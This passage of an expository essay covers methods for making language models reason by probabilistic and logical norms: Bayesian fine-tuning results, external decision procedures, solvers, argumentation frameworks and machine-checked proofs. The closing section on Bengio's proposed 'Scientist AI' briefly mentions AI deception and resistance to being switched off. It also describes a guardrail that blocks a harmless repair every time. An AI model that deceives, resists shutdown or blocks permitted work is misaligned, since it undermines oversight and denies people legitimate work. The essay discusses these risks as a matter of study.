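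The Bayesian Assistant picked the traveller's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing gets 33%. Google's Gemma 2 9B got 37% after one round and no better after five, while the much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%. People who took the assistant's role reached 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then gave three small models further training on 6,240 five-round conversations. One copy of each model learned to repeat the recommendations of an assistant that always knew the correct flight. Another learned to repeat the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, in per cent, on flights and on two tasks that weren't in the training:

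| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
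| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Training on the guesses worked better than training on the correct answers in all nine comparisons. The comparisons were unusually well controlled, because the two copies of each model had the same amount of training and differed only in the recommendations they learned to repeat.

The result is surprising because the coin experiment by Ortega and colleagues showed that a network can learn to follow Bayes' rule from outcomes alone, though it needs enough examples. Suppose that, given the evidence after one round, flight A is the traveller's favourite in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. A model trained on correct answers should eventually learn to recommend A, but 40% of its examples point to another flight. The Bayesian Assistant would normally recommend A in all of these cases, so a model trained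 on its recommendations needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. This may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more examples.

The researchers tested two other explanations for the gain on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers helped only by keeping the model from memorising. Random mistakes should then help too, but accuracy after five rounds was only 45% when 40% of the correct answers were replaced with random wrong ones. The second was that the Bayesian Assistant might have passed on the useful assumption that all travellers are equally common. When it started instead from probabilities opposite to Gemma's expectations, the model trained on it reached 66%, down from 76% but still above the 61% from training on correct answers. In both tests, the Bayesian Assistant was still programmed with the rule that travellers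 add up weighted features, which the models had to learn, so some of the gain may come from knowledge of the task rather than from Bayes' rule.

The hotel task resembles the flight task, but the web shopping task used descriptions of real products, and Qiu and colleagues considered it too complicated for an exact Bayesian program. Bayesian training had a smaller lead over training on correct answers in web shopping, between 3 and 12 points. Training directly on shopping data beat both, scoring 81% to 84%. Bayesian training is therefore most useful where such data is hard to collect.

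With 500 real people as the travellers, the Bayesian-trained models again did better than those trained on correct answers, but they didn't beat the original model in every family. The original models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, though they learned nothing from later rounds. When people chose against their stated preferences, as they sometimes did, the Bayesian-trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. The Assistant assumes that people never choose wrongly, so a single careless choice can reduce the probability of a traveller's real preferences to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. A version that allowed for careless choices would avoid this, so the problem is the Assistant's assumption about people rather than the norm.

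In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to imitate a Bayesian also reason like one. They estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity. They then altered that activity to resemble a different belief, for example that the traveller wants low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. On a scale where .5 is chance, the Bayesian-trained Gemma scored .77 and the one trained on correct answers scored .52. So the first model's beliefs partly determined its choices, while the second's hardly affected them.

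Tsvilodub and colleagues also extracted each model's beliefs and calculated the expected utilities with an ordinary program. This raised the Bayesian-trained Gemma's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from .84 to .86, but raised the other model's from .69 to .78. Explicit calculation seems to help most when a model hasn't already learned to do something equivalent.

All three trained models are small and date from 2024. Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would also improve. The 2026 study reused the same small models. The best current models have less room for improvement, at least on Potash's test of coherence.

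A Bayesian teacher may be unnecessary if coherence is the only aim. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated themselves. The second stage gradually made the models' degrees of belief more coherent, even though they had no ideal reasoner to imitate.

### Calculating the decision outside the model

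A designer can also leave the model unchanged and prescribe the steps by which it reaches a decision. *DeLLMa* (2024) turns expected utility theory into such a procedure:

1. The model lists the unknown facts that could affect the user's goal.
2. It estimates the probability of each possible value of those facts.
3. It provides a utility for each combination of facts and action.
4. The procedure calculates the expected utility of each action and returns the highest.

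Suppose a farmer asks whether to plant potatoes or onions, and the model lists one unknown, whether the summer will be wet. It gives a wet summer a probability of .3. It gives potatoes a utility of 8 in a wet summer and 5 in a dry one, and onions 2 and 7. Potatoes then have an expected utility of .3 × 8 + .7 × 5 = 5.9 and onions .3 × 2 + .7 × 7 = 5.5, so the procedure recommends potatoes. If the model had put the probability of a wet summer at .2, the procedure would have recommended onions, by 6.0 to 5.6. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the remaining risk of error is in the estimates, which the farmer can see.

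It also uses several times as much computation as a direct answer. A fair baseline would be the same model using the same amount of computation, perhaps by answering repeatedly and taking the majority answer.

The flight experiment offers some evidence on the last step. Qiu and colleagues asked each model what the traveller wanted, one feature at a time, and had an ordinary program choose the flight from the answers. Compared with having the model choose directly, this raised final accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but lowered it from 37% to 34% for Qwen. Telling Gemma to think step by step raised its direct-choice accuracy to only 39%, so the extra computation used by the questions probably doesn't explain its gain.

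Gemma's errors came partly from how it chose flights. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's description of the traveller's preferences, it still picked the right flight only 38% of the time. The outside program reached 62% using the beliefs Gemma reported after receiving that description. After Bayesian training, the program did slightly worse than Gemma when it used Gemma's reported beliefs. The gap was much larger for Qwen, which scored 68% when it chose flights directly, while the program scored 36% using Qwen's reported beliefs. Qwen had learned to choose well without learning to state the traveller's preferences, so a procedure that relies on a model's reports can lose some of what the model has learned.

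In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a Bayesian network, rather than the language model, calculates the final probability. The model lists factors that affect an outcome and gives rough probabilities where it has enough information. The paper reports estimates 30% better than the models' direct answers. The method resembles Pathfinder, with the language model in place of the expert.

The gain may not last, because the best current models already give direct answers close to what their other answers imply. Weaker models have more incoherence to correct, but making their estimates more coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

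In another approach, the model writes a probabilistic program, a formal description of the situation from which ordinary software can calculate probabilities. Qiu and colleagues think such hybrids could be more robust and easier to interpret than a language model alone, but point out that they work only where someone can state the problem's structure explicitly. A trained model could apply what it had learned about flights to shopping, for which the researchers had no formal description.

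### Handing the logic to a solver

For deduction, the outside program is usually a solver, which derives conclusions from formal premises. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes three such systems from 2023. In SatLM, the language model translates the question and a solver derives the answer. Logic-LM does the same with a formal language suited to each task. LINC has the model translate the question several times and takes the majority answer, to reduce the effect of bad translations.

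A solver can't commit the fallacies that language models commit when a conclusion sounds plausible, but it doesn't check whether its premises are correct. For example, the rule "Nobody may enter without a ticket" means "if someone may enter, they have a ticket". If the model mistranslates it as "if someone has a ticket, they may enter", the solver will validly prove from this premise that Ana may enter because she has a ticket. The original rule doesn't justify that answer, since the event may be full or for adults only.

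Voting helps if the mistakes are independent. If each translation is right 80% of the time and all the wrong ones lead to the same wrong answer, the majority of three is right .8^3 + 3 × .8^2 × .2 = 89.6% of the time. But if the wording causes the same mistake each time, three translations are no better than one. Voting also triples the computation, so for a fair comparison, a model without a solver should get three votes too.

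*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls translating natural language into logic the main challenge for methods that use outside solvers. It avoids this step by having the model itself reason in a symbolic notation, which gives up the solver's guarantee. The paper also describes LoGiPT, a model trained on the recorded steps of solvers, the logical counterpart of training on a Bayesian's guesses. Researchers were still publishing on the translation problem in October 2026, when *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) appeared.

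Newer models can still benefit from a solver. On the questions about "all" and "some" that gave GPT-5.4 trouble, a solver would give the same answer to every version of a question if the model translated them all into equivalent premises. But o4-mini was already so consistent in Gu and Chen's tests that even a few translation errors could cancel the benefit.

### Weighing arguments by a formal rule

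Most questions can't be settled by proof. For these, researchers have combined language models with argumentation frameworks, which descend from Pollock's OSCAR and from Dung's theory of arguments that attack one another. Pollock had to write OSCAR's kinds of reasons by hand, whereas a language model is trained on arguments about almost every subject and can generate them on request.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model builds a framework of arguments about a claim and a formal method derives the verdict from that framework. The goal was answers that people can explain and contest, rather than just more accurate ones.

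Suppose the first argument is that a mushroom is safe to eat because it looks like a field mushroom. A second argument attacks this because a poisonous species looks the same. A third attacks the second because the poisonous species doesn't grow in that country. With only these arguments, the mushroom is judged safe. A user who knows that the poisonous species arrived last year can add that as a fourth argument. This defeats the third argument and restores the second, so the mushroom is no longer judged safe. The user can see which argument changed the verdict, and the model doesn't need retraining.

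The explanation is faithful insofar as the formal rule did produce the verdict from those arguments. But the model generates the arguments and specifies which of them attack each other, so if it leaves out the poisonous species, the verdict will be that the mushroom is safe to eat.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) compared several of these methods and found that the benefit depends on the task and on how a designer builds and uses the arguments. A qualitative method improved on the baselines at checking facts against retrieved documents. A quantitative method beat the other argumentation methods at making decisions by debate in matched configurations, but this doesn't show that it beats using no argumentation. These results are modest for a theory that Pollock expected to be the core of a rational agent, though people may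 want answers they can challenge for reasons other than accuracy.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a language model can reason in any way, and a checker can test whether the resulting proof follows the norms of logic. Lean is a programming language in which people or models state theorems and write out proofs in full detail. A small program, the kernel, checks each step. Logic is much more practical as a standard for proofs than as a procedure for finding them, because checking a finished proof is usually manageable, while finding one can take an impractical amount of time.

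If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and the permitted axioms, unless the kernel is faulty. The model must supply everything else, including the idea, the steps and often the formal statement.

In December 2026 an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. Rotating ordinary space about an axis, for example, leaves the axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, keeps some closed subspace within itself, other than zero alone and the whole space. The model constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

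*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows how much checking remains after a model has written a proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three different checkers accepted it. They also looked for gaps, which Lean allows an author to leave for later, and found none.

The auditors then checked that the theorem was the right one. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. A proof for Banach spaces instead of Hilbert spaces would have passed the kernel but established nothing new. Go Check Yourself independently wrote out the statement using Lean's standard mathematical library and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also deleted the condition that the subspace be closed. The proof then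 failed, as it should, because without that condition every operator keeps some subspace within itself.

Two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, claimed that every operator on a separable Hilbert space has a subspace of the required kind. The checked proof contradicts both. Without a checker, mathematicians would have had to read the conflicting arguments to find the mistakes.

The kernel's guarantee can cover much less than the papers that accompany a proof. On December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which pairs every number with exactly one number. Both the function and its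 inverse, the cube root, are continuous, but the cube root has no finite slope at zero, so this match isn't smooth in both directions. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary sphere continuously, but no match between them is smooth in both directions.

The model wrote six papers, which construct families of exotic spheres. The Lean theorem states only that the conjecture is false, and one exotic sphere is enough to prove that. GeekRadar notes that the theorem leaves out the claim that there are infinitely many. The lead paper distinguishes the spaces with Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a count of objects called monopoles.

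Kim Morrison (2026), who had helped develop the mathematics behind the Khovanov route, pointed out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the route had no Lean proof yet. Morrison started a project to write one and invited readers to use their own AIs to work on the missing parts.

Translation errors are common here too. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem claimed in their paper. The kernel can't detect this mismatch because it has no access to the paper's English text. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

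The checker doesn't seem to have helped the models find these ideas. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model first found the arguments, for roughly $2,000 in total. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and only afterwards did the model translate them into Lean. So the norm made the results more reliable but didn't make the model better at reasoning. The added reliability is useful because even a small error can force a withdrawal. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written papers within a day in October because of a sign error, the kind of error a kernel catches in a formal proof.

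As models become more capable, checkers become more useful, but outside calculations of expected utility may become less necessary. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person has read. Anyone assessing it has to rely on the six checkers that accepted it and on their own reading of the theorem's statement. But outside mathematics and some kinds of software, few questions can be stated exactly enough for a checker to be used.

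### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed building a whole system around the norms of probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate Bayesian probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It would generate theories to explain data and answer questions by weighing those theories. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. The researchers hope that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

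The paper describes a design, so it has no measured gain over a baseline. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it. The nearest experimental evidence comes from the flight task, where training on a Bayesian's guesses gave small models beliefs that they partly used. But that task had 624 possible travellers, and an ordinary program could calculate the right answer for every example. Nobody can do that for theories of the world in general, so a Scientist AI would have to learn from approximations that no one can fully check.

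Bayesian norms are in one respect safer in a predictor than in an agent. A bad prior can make an agent like AIXI follow a useless policy forever, but a system that only predicts soon corrects most such mistakes, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts.

That protection weakens once the predictor serves as a guardrail. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and it estimates a 3% chance of such harm from a certain kind of power station repair when the true figure is 0.1%. It will block the repair every time, so there will be no outcomes to correct the estimate. The operators would have to get evidence elsewhere, such as from simulations or closely supervised trials, and decide how much is enough to overrule the guardrail.
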